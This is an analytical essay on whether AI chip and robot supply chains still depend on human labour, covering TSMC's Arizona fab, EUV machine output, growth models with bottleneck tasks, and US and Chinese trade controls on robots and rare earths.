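TSMC and Tesla evidently both think that making advanced chips takes experience that manuals can't replace. TSMC's first Arizona fab relied mainly on engineers from Taiwan when volume production began in 2024, according to World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that the company sent more than 1,000 of them on three-year postings. Staff from Taiwan at one stage made up half the workforce, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *50 percent of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan*. Arizona already had an established chip industry, but its workers mostly knew older processes. The Standard's *Tesla seeks Taiwan chip engineers for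 Terafab project* found Tesla advertising in Taiwan for engineers with more than five years in advanced chip making to work on its planned Terafab plant.

The trial run in Arizona nevertheless went more smoothly than TSMC expected, according to Yeh Chun-hsien, a Taiwanese minister quoted in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The site made $514 million in profit in 2025, its first full year of mass production. So about a thousand experienced engineers, working with new local staff, could get a fab running on another continent within a few years. This doesn't contradict Lee, because the experts were on site, their colleagues in Taiwan could advise them, and TSMC was already using the same process at home.

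Much of the other work is easier to learn. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reports that most of TSMC's workers are engineers or technicians. Technicians need neither a degree nor industry experience, according to ABC15's *TSMC targets veterans for high-tech careers at expanding Phoenix chip plant*, and TSMC also invites people with no experience to apply in its *Manufacturing Specialist* advertisement. Local colleges train manufacturing specialists in 11 weeks, and apprenticeships for technicians who look after tools and processes take 18 to 24 months. A fairly small group of engineers therefore seems to hold the knowledge that is hardest to replace, although a fab can't run without technicians either.

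Many of the three-year postings are now ending, which provides a better test. If the share of good chips does not fall after most of those engineers go home, they will have passed on what they know in about three years. AI might then learn the same things by recording their work. If TSMC has to keep extending the postings, that will support Lee's view.

AI is already helping with some of the diagnosis. Chip makers have long used software to adjust tool settings from one batch of wafers to the next. ASML reports that its engineers now use AI to diagnose machines at customers' plants, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient. It has also invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to explore using AI in its products and operations. This suggests that companies are turning experience into data, as Cotra expects. But people still do the repairs, and ASML doesn't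 report how many faults AI finds that an experienced engineer would have missed. A record of rare faults that AI diagnosed without an expert's help would be much more persuasive.

### Could chips hold back the doubling?

Binder's calculation assumes that chip production can expand along with everything else. A reader of his first post on the industrial explosion still expected fairly fast growth, but objected that doubling leading-edge chip production every year with current technology could be difficult, and might be the main obstacle to doubling total physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a robot economy would need, even if computing is expensive, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production more.

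The reader wasn't convinced, arguing that a huge increase in spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that the shortage might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another commenter said that leading-edge chips need EUV machines, but that older types should be much easier to scale up. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector in his model.

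Binder's answer works well for an economy that is already growing steadily. Suppose a fab takes two and a half years to build, so the average delay is 1.25 years. At a growth rate of 0.7 a year, that delay multiplies the capital that chip making needs by e^(0.7 × 1.25), or 2.4. If chip making would otherwise need 1% of all capital (an invented figure), it would need 2.4% with the delay, which would hardly slow the economy as a whole.

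Getting there from today's industry is harder. ASML (2026) expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans 30% more for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. ASML's chief executive says the 2026 figure is more than 50% higher than 2025's. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already in use, so there will be roughly 340 by the end of 2026. To double that in one year, ASML would have to build about 340 machines in 2027, four times as many as it plans. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, the total will double by the end of 2029.

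These plans could still change, since output is limited partly by caution about expanding. Patel said in March that ASML's suppliers hadn't really tried to expand, and that even a very aggressive effort would raise output to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. Four months later, ASML was considering a plan that would pass that number in 2028. By October it expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and was looking at adding more than the second 30%, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Newer machines are also faster. ASML's latest standard EUV model handles 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

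Very capable AI would help with only some of this. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI could do the engineering 100 to 1,000 times faster and quickly train more repair technicians, who are in short supply. But without humanoid robots, ASML would still depend on specialised suppliers with limited manufacturing capacity, and customers would still wait 12 to 18 months for a machine.

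Fabs are also slow to build. TSMC said in April that a new one takes two to three years and that there are "no shortcuts". Its second Arizona fab was originally due to start production in 2026. The company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to 2027.

Packaging has grown much faster. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging that AI chips need rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. It doubled about every ten and a half months, roughly the pace Binder calculates for a whole automated economy. Packaging started from a small base and is simpler than fabrication, but its growth shows that one step in the chain can keep up that pace for at least two years, even with human labour.

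AI companies could also take a larger share of existing production. Epoch AI estimates that the four biggest designers of AI chips used over 90% of this packaging and of the fast memory that goes with it in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that AI accounts for 20 to 25% of all EUV exposures, including those for memory. If AI got all of them, it would have four to five times as many exposures as in 2025, or slightly more than two doublings, without another EUV machine. Patel doubts that phone and PC makers have much more to give up, but in Cotra's plague test those companies would not be competing for chips.

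How many chips would be enough is even less certain. Patel works out how many EUV machines a gigawatt of AI chips requires:

1. The most advanced wafers need about 20 EUV exposures each, and 55,000 of them need 1.1 million.
2. Memory and the other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages about 590,000 a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5 machines.

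Patel expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of chips a year if AI used them all. Enverus expects AI's share to be about 30%, which would give 60 gigawatts, yet its central forecast is only 25 gigawatts. The result also depends heavily on machine speed. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, far below ASML's figure of 230. At 150 an hour, a gigawatt of chips would need fewer than two machines.

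Even at the lower forecast, chip production could support a great many robots and automated office workers. Binder assumes that one server uses about 12 kilowatts and replaces about 130 people, so a gigawatt of servers would replace roughly 11 million. One year's production of 25 gigawatts would replace 270 million, more than the entire US workforce. But if each automated worker needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the range Carlsmith considers plausible, the same chips would replace only 2.7 million. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if computing cost 1,000 times more than he assumes, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

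If Binder's central figures are right, chips probably wouldn't limit the first few doublings of the economy, and the critic's guess that a shortage would come later seems reasonable. But if AI needs much more computing power than a human brain, chips could be the main limit from the start.

### What a proper count would require

Cotra has called for a regular count of the people AI still needs. Whoever does the count would first have to decide whether the AI population only has to maintain its hardware or has to double every year. The 12,000 construction jobs in Arizona are among the most important for doubling but mostly don't count for maintenance. The count would also need a rule on whether to include the farmers and doctors who keep the fab workers alive, since AI that depends on fab workers depends on them as well.

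Input-output tables offer a way to avoid counting anyone twice. In the notation of Binder's model, the number of workers is

*N* = *ℓ*(I − A − D)⁻¹*y*

where *y* is what AI companies buy from each industry in a year, A is what each industry uses up, D is the worn-out capital it has to replace, and *ℓ* is the number of workers per dollar of output. Each person appears once, in the industry where they work.

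For example, suppose AI companies buy $1 billion of servers from firms that employ one person per $1 million of output, or 1,000 workers. Those firms spend 60% of their revenue, or $600 million, on chips. The chip makers employ two people per $1 million of output, which adds 1,200 workers. They spend 20% of their revenue, or $120 million, on materials from suppliers that employ four people per $1 million of output, which adds another 480. The total is 2,680 workers, fewer than half of whom work for chip makers.

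Such tables would have to cover many countries, because American data alone would miss most of the chip workers. The United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Industry categories are also too broad to separate EUV mirrors from other optical equipment. Surveys of individual factories would have to fill those gaps.

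Until someone does this, prices give a rough check on the guesses. The $50 billion cost of a gigawatt data centre all becomes someone's wages, profits or other income. If there were one worker for every $100,000 (another invented figure), building a gigawatt would take 500,000 people working for a year, and 25 gigawatts would take 12.5 million. Chip companies' large profits would lower that number, while low wages in some mining countries would raise it. The estimate also leaves out the people who run existing data centres and power stations. "Tens of millions" is therefore believable for the end of the decade, but it may be too high for today's smaller output.

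Dividing shared workers in proportion to AI's purchases would also understate how many people AI production would have to keep. If AI chips take 12% of the wafers at a fab with 6,000 workers, they account for 720 jobs. But a fab that made only those chips would still need people who could repair every type of tool, so it might need several thousand workers. A useful count would give both the amount of work AI requires and the number of people needed to keep its production running.

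It should also record how long each job takes to learn, since graduates of an 11-week course are much easier to replace than engineers with years of experience on particular tools.

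## Whether a few remaining human tasks would hold back growth

Binder thinks that if machines learned to do 95% of the work in the economy, the remaining human tasks would slow growth less than it seems. Displaced workers could move to those tasks, so Binder calculates that output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Many growth economists expect the last few tasks to hold back the rest of the economy. They and Binder disagree mostly about how far extra machine work can make up for scarce human work, and how soon machines will take over the last tasks.

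### Moving workers into the last twentieth

Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year, and five of them do tasks that robots can't. Once robots take over the other 95 jobs, all 100 people can do the remaining tasks, which is enough to make 2,000 machines a year. Growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 doublings, so if output doubled every year, labour would run short after a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. This forecast is fairly optimistic, since the tasks that remain would probably be the hardest to automate.

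The calculation also assumes that every displaced worker moves to the remaining human tasks. If only a tenth do, the number of workers on those tasks rises from five to 14.5, so output can rise only 2.9-fold.

Retraining is the most obvious difficulty. A displaced office worker could learn some chip-plant jobs in a few months, but not the ones that take years of experience. If one of the original five workers has a skill that nobody else can learn in time, extra people in the other four jobs won't help. AI that coaches workers through earpieces, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, might shorten the training considerably.

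It wouldn't bring the workers to the job, though. That is a problem for Lee's scattered repair work, because a surplus of former accountants in London doesn't help a mine in Chile unless some of them move there and Chile lets them in.

Higher pay would persuade some people to move. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. But people who had grown rich from shares or received generous government payments might not want to repair power lines.

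*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models some of this friction. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Wages outside cognitive occupations rise 34% above what they would have been without AI, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so physical work stays with people. It also assumes that workers who switch occupation earn the full new wage at once, which probably understates how hard it is to start again.

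### The scarcest input

The opposing idea is that production, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. A factory with unlimited steel but no electricity makes nothing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to automation, arguing that scarce human work would limit output even if machines did most tasks almost for free.

How much the remaining human tasks would hold back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work and firms respond by cutting the ratio of human to machine work by about 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and engines in a car. Below one, every input is essential, and if one is limited, output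 stays finite even with an infinite amount of the others.

In the standard formula, output is

*Y* = (0.95 *M*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + 0.05 *H*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *M* is the amount of machine work and *H* the amount of human work. Both start at 1, and 0.05 is the weight of the human tasks. When *σ* is 0.5, this simplifies to

*Y* = 1 / (0.95/*M* + 0.05/*H*).

When *σ* is 0.5 and human work stays at 1, ten times as much machine work raises output 6.9-fold and a hundred times as much raises it 16.8-fold, but output can never rise more than 20-fold. When *σ* is 0.25, the limit is about 2.7-fold, and ten times as much machine work comes very close to it. In general, the limit is 20^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

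Moving workers into the human tasks increases *H* and raises the limit in proportion. If everyone moves, *H* becomes 20 and the limit becomes 20^(1/(1−*σ*)). These results follow from a model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025). The table shows how many times larger output could become with unlimited machine work.

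| Displaced workers who move | *σ* close to 0 | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 7.9 | 58 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 28 | 210 |
| All | 20 | 54 | 400 |

Binder's limit of 20 is in the bottom left corner. He is therefore cautious about substitution but very optimistic about workers moving. Any higher elasticity would raise his limit. If half of the workers moved and the elasticity were 0.25, output could still grow 28-fold, or nearly five doublings. However, growth would slow well before output reached the limit.

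### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a limit of 3.6 if nobody moves and about 72 if everybody does. They base this on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as an upper bound, because real firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that some estimates are above one, in which case scarce human work wouldn't cap output.

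Jones and Tonetti also note that although computing power has grown enormously since 2000, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. This is as expected if the elasticity is below one, because when an input becomes very abundant, its price then falls faster than its quantity grows.

These are averages for broad parts of the economy, and the last human tasks in a chip plant could be much harder or easier to work around. The elasticity may also change over time. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a constant value and describes this as quite simplified. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for energy and other inputs are often far below one in the short run but rise significantly when firms have longer to adapt. The same might be true of human tasks, since a company short of technicians can eventually redesign its machines to need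 fewer of them.

### How fast the last tasks disappear

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed human share of 5%, but engineers would presumably keep reducing it. In Trammell and Korinek's model, each halving of the remaining share lets the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks. This quadruples the limit on output if *σ* is 0.5 and doubles it if *σ* is close to zero. Once machines are plentiful, output can therefore double every year if the human share halves every two years with *σ* at 0.5, or every year with *σ* close to zero.

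With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the share of tasks left to humans would have to halve about every 17 months. They estimate that US businesses have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, a rate that halves the share every 41 years. At the 4% a year in their computer-industry scenario, halving it would still take 17 years.

This explains their slow forecasts better than any permanent human task does. They find that if past trends continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Whether 3% of tasks stay human forever or machines eventually do everything barely changes that path over the next 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

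Their historical figures are shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades, and they call this measurement "heroic". A bigger problem is that past automation mostly used machines built for one job. If Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, one improvement in software could automate thousands of tasks at once, so the historical rate would be a poor guide to future automation.

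Most of the disagreement is about this question. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a blog post replying to Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects automation to happen much earlier, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

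Other models allow faster growth despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they collect data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment shifts towards those with little data, and machines eventually take over every task. That is encouraging for robotics, though investment can do little to produce data on very rare faults.

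### Which tasks are left

A remaining human task can slow the growth of industry only if industry needs it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or if its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. His examples of bottlenecks include energy production, logistics and infrastructure maintenance, while the arts, hospitality and customer support are probably supplementary.

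Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows as fast as computing power. But he assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that it can control machines to do physical work. His result therefore doesn't show whether robots will be able to do the last jobs in a mine or a fab, and he gives no dates.

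Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include looking after a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles work in the AI hardware chain. Bayesian Investor similarly predicts that the weak links in industry after 2030 will mostly be things like energy, and Binder says that it doesn't matter to industrial growth whether AI can replace babysitters.

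Trammell and Korinek show how an economy's stock of machines could grow much faster than its consumption. If machines can build more machines without people, the stock can grow rapidly even though consumer services still need human labour. In one version of their model, where capital earns a third of the income from consumer goods and services, consumption would double every three years if the stock of machines doubled every year. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour were below one, consumption would grow much more slowly, even as the stock of machines kept growing rapidly.

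Trammell and Korinek also consider a skill that only a fixed number of workers have. If that skill accounts for 5% of costs and the elasticity is exactly one, the economy's long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20%, or a doubling every three and a half years. They assume that machines can do a given share of tasks and work out what follows. They don't estimate how likely any of this is or ask which of those tasks are physical.

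Physical work also matters a lot in Jones and Tonetti's model. They imagine AI becoming infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by only 18%. This estimate leaves out new inventions and displaced workers moving to other jobs, but it illustrates how much could depend on robots even if AI became superintelligent.

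### Fast growth without independence

An economy could grow very quickly and still fail Cotra's plague test. In the example with 100 workers, all 100 are doing essential tasks after the economy grows 20-fold. Each machine takes a twentieth as much human work as before, but the economy needs just as many people. If they died, production would stop once stocks ran out. In the formula, output falls to zero without human work whenever *σ* is one or less, however many robots there are.

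An economy could also be independent but grow slowly. One in which robots did every task, but so clumsily that industry took 30 years to double, would pass the plague test, while one that doubled every year but relied on 1,000 irreplaceable engineers would fail. Employment figures can also be misleading, because millions of nurses, musicians and priests might keep their jobs even if machines could run the economy without people.

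The few people who remained essential could have a lot of bargaining power over the AI companies. If *σ* is 0.5 and nobody else can do their work, their share of income rises from 5% to 50% by the time output has grown tenfold, so their total pay rises a hundredfold. Such high pay would also give the companies a very strong reason to automate their jobs. Restrepo finds that when a technical breakthrough automates the last task a group of workers can do, their wages drop suddenly.

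### Measurements that would help

Economic growth would be a poor early test because the different futures Jones and Tonetti describe look alike for a long time, so more specific data would help sooner. Trammell and Korinek report that one of the two has examined the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence so far that machines are driving a growth explosion.

The share of costs that goes to the remaining human tasks would help researchers measure the elasticity. Suppose an industry doubles its output with the same people doing the same tasks. If those tasks started at 5% of costs, their share would rise to 10% if *σ* is 0.5, but to 40% if it is 0.25. Researchers would need figures for a whole industry, because a single factory pays whatever wages the wider market sets. They would also have to account for any tasks that machines took over in the meantime.

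Cotra's proposed list of who does what along the hardware chain would show how quickly the human share is shrinking. If that share halved every year or two, Binder's fast growth would be plausible even with a low elasticity. If it fell by 2 to 4% a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's data, the last tasks would hold growth back for decades. Records of how long displaced workers take to become useful in the remaining tasks, and how many refuse to move, would test Binder's other assumption.

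None of these figures would show whether the chain could run without people. To test this, companies could keep everyone out of a plant for a month, leave the robots with a normal stock of parts, and record what stopped first and whether the robots could restart it. Repeating the trial at the plant's suppliers would reveal more, because a fab might run well until it needed a part that only a person could make.

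## Trade controls and state support for the robot industry

The most restrictive measure so far is the FCC's listing of 28 July 2026, which keeps new foreign-made mobile robots off the American market. Almost anything that emits radio energy needs FCC authorisation before a company can import, market or sell it in the United States, and equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get it. A 2019 law requires the FCC to add equipment to the list once security agencies find that it poses an unacceptable risk.

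For its first few years the list named particular companies, starting with Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the agencies have added whole categories of foreign-made equipment, regardless of maker. Drones came first, then routers, then robots and power inverters (devices that convert direct current for the grid).

### Which robots the rule covers

Under the full definition in Mondaq (2026), an advanced robotic device is a machine that moves along the ground and works at a distance from its operator, following commands or its own sensors. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it or collects data. The definition excludes cars, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

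An arm bolted to the floor is therefore exempt, but the same arm on a wheeled base is not, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) points out. This distinction makes some sense as a defence against hijacking, since a mobile robot can do more kinds of damage, but it does little to secure the supply of factory equipment.

A robot built in the United States counts as domestic only if more than 65% of its parts, by cost, are American. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029. If a robot's parts cost $20,000 and $14,000 of that is for American parts, its American share is 70%. That is enough for delivery through 2028, but to qualify from 2029, the maker would have to replace more than $1,000 of foreign parts with American ones.

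The owner's nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese company could pass by building robots in Ohio from mostly American parts, and an American start-up would fail if it assembled Chinese parts there. A separate rule, in force since 13 October, bars products containing certain chips from companies named on the list, such as Huawei. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't cover parts from every foreign robot maker.

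Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale, including Unitree's G1, a humanoid that many American researchers use, but their makers can't change the hardware. An earlier FCC rule would also have blocked security patches for these robots, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. That would have left known flaws unfixed, so the FCC is allowing software updates until at least January 2029.

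Researchers and companies can also import up to 4,000 units of each new model for genuine testing or product development. That limit is high for humanoids, since buyers worldwide bought only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40. For now, the rule mainly stops companies from selling new foreign models in large numbers, and its effect will grow as the old models become outdated.

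### Approval in return for American factories

A company whose robots fail the test can ask the Department of War for conditional approval. It has to list the robot's parts and where they come from, name anyone who owns at least 5% of the company, and identify suppliers it couldn't replace. It must also give a plan, with dates, for making the robots in the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

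In September, the first approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026), neither approval has an end date. Each lasts as long as the company keeps to its plan and its products pass later checks.

Seven robot companies had approvals by late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). None is Chinese, and four are based in the United States, so the rule binds American companies as well as foreign ones. Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) reported more exemptions in November.

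Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026) reports that the average review for conditional approval now takes 24 days, down from 40. Across all four categories (robots, drones, routers and inverters), 71 companies have approvals and have together promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs, an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs per company.

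Congress is considering a narrower control. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Though limited to one buyer, the ban would cover old models as well as new ones.

### Intel's vehicles

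The FCC's rule may cover vehicles used in chip plants. Intel uses automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that follow set routes, to move wafers and supplies around its American fabs. In August the FCC said that such vehicles may count as advanced robotic devices even if they only follow predefined paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The ceiling-mounted vehicles that carry wafers in many fabs may be exempt, because the definition excludes anything that runs only on rails.

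Intel wasn't sure that the rule covered its carts, but it asked for a waiver on 16 October "out of an abundance of caution". It told the FCC that no American supplier made suitable replacements and that switching would take years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots* names the Japanese companies Murata Machinery and Daifuku as the biggest suppliers of such carts.

The FCC agreed six days later. According to Infobae's *Intel obtuvo una excepción para seguir usando robots extranjeros en sus plantas* (2026), Intel can change the hardware and software as needed to keep the vehicles running until October 2027. It must then show that it has replaced them or ask for more time. This was the FCC's first hardware waiver for robots. Because the FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, other chip makers can't easily tell what it would let them do.

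The waiver covers only specific vehicles that Intel already has. A company building a new fab can still buy an authorised model if its maker hasn't altered it, but a newer model would need its own approval. Tom's Hardware expects other chip makers with American fabs to need similar waivers, including TSMC, Samsung and Elon Musk's Terafab, which is under construction. However, the Department of War had already approved guided vehicles from an American and a South Korean company, so Murata and Daifuku could probably get approval too if they agreed to build in the United States.

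The Intel case shows that a rule aimed largely at humanoids and robot dogs can easily affect the AI hardware chain. If a fab can't repair its carts, it may have to stop, however good its lithography machines are. The quick waiver also shows that officials put chip production ahead of strict enforcement.

The inverter listing affects another step in the chain. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) describes inverters as a key part of the power supply for AI data centres. Within a month, the government narrowed the listing to inverters that connect to the public grid and exempted those that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit.

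### Tariffs that may follow

Section 232 could affect far more equipment. Proclamation 11077, which President Trump signed on 28 October 2026, covers robots, including the fixed arms that the FCC left out, as well as industrial machinery and parts. So far it binds only the government, requiring the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with other countries and report back within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027.

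If the talks fail, the president could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that if there is no effective agreement after 180 days, the law requires him to take whatever other action he considers necessary to remove the threat. As of mid-November, the government had imposed no new duties and had not said which tariff codes they would cover.

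Drone policy is a likely model for robot policy. The FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, and the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) imposed tariffs in August, after a Section 232 investigation. When deciding whether to grant a drone maker tariff relief, the Commerce Department may consider whether the company already has a conditional approval. Steptoe suggests that robot tariffs could work the same way. A robot maker could then use one plan for an American factory to avoid both the ban and the tariffs.

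Importers of some machines already pay tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper products. The Commerce Department has given certain industrial robots and components some relief from the steel and aluminium tariffs, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026). In June 2026 the president cut tariff rates on mobile industrial machinery to 25% or lower until the end of 2027. NAM's *President Trump Adjusts Section 232 Metal Tariffs* gives forklifts and bulldozers as examples.

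The White House said in *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* that it made that cut to support the American businesses and factories that use the machines. The government therefore accepted that taxing machinery hurts the companies that need it, a few months before threatening to tax much more machinery.

### China's controls on magnets and other exports

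China's strongest controls are on materials. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that help magnets work when hot. In October 2025 China added five more elements, along with some processing equipment and technology. It also claimed control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October rules a month later as part of a deal with the United States.

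On 9 November, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, but only by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April rules have stayed in force throughout, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate pause covers metals used in some chips, such as gallium and germanium.

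| What China controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force; each sale needs a licence |
| Five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Drones, their main parts and related technology for the United States | In force since 5 August 2026; strict review of each sale |

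The rules still in force matter more to robot makers than the truce does, because those rules cover dysprosium. Licensing also lets China favour some buyers and delay others without announcing a ban.

Stockpiling dysprosium could help for a while, since robots are still few. Alden estimates that each humanoid contains 35 to 79 grams, so the roughly 50,000 that makers will ship worldwide this year contain only about two to four tonnes. Ten million robots a year would require 200 times as much. But robot makers need finished magnets, so a stockpile of raw dysprosium would help only a country with plants to make them.

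China also retaliated directly against the FCC's robot ban. Two days after the ban took effect, China's commerce ministry called it "discriminatory treatment and suppression" and threatened countermeasures, according to Anadolu's *China urges US to revoke ban on foreign humanoids, warns of countermeasures* (2026). On 5 August, China tightened controls on drone exports and barred anyone in the country from dealing with Compliance Testing, an American company it accused of helping the FCC. *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, adds that China suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies and opened a security investigation into imported office equipment.

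None of the measures announced that day restricted robot exports. This fits China's commercial interests, since Chinese companies want to sell robots abroad. Blocking those sales would give American rivals the protected market that the US government wants for them.

### Loans, funds and national plans

American support for robot makers comes mostly from general industrial programmes. The Department of War's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that want to make more robots and industrial machinery. Another programme combines private money with government-guaranteed loans for investment funds, and a third gives small manufacturers technical advice. Members of both parties have introduced a bill to create a National Robotics Commission, which could recommend a strategy that Congress would then have to fund.

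The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, wants Congress to go further and offer subsidies and tax incentives for making and using robots. But American robot companies may not be short of capital. Manufacturing Dive (2026) cites an estimate that they received 52% of the $9.4 billion in venture capital invested in robotics worldwide last year. That is about $4.9 billion, more than all 71 companies with FCC approvals have promised to invest. Weak demand may be a bigger problem, in which case helping factories buy robots would do more than lending to the companies that build them.

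China supports both the production and the use of robots. In March 2025 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a venture fund for AI, robotics and other new technologies, which it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. Later that year the industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Common standards could matter as much as funding, because they would make expansion less risky for parts makers.

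By November 2025 China's planning agency was warning of a bubble. It said that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids and that too many of the products were alike. Overcapacity would hurt those companies, but if much better robot software arrived while factories were half idle, China could raise output without waiting a year for new buildings.

Other governments are spending less on more varied aims. South Korea launched an alliance of companies and universities in April 2025 to make the country a leader in humanoids by 2030, with more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) of planned public and private investment. Japan's Moonshot research programme aims to develop AI robots that learn by themselves and work alongside people by 2050. In October 2025, the European Union's Apply AI strategy put about €1 billion towards the use of AI across many industries, including robotics.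 These sums aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and some also include funding for other technologies.

### Do import limits slow automation or build capacity?

Import limits can do both, but the FCC's ban is too recent for good evidence on either. The clearest near-term harm involves warehouse robots. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, told Manufacturing Dive that American companies buy them from China and Europe partly because they are cheaper. He said a foreign maker that doesn't think an American factory is worthwhile may keep selling its old model. American warehouses would then fall behind even though they paid no more for their robots.

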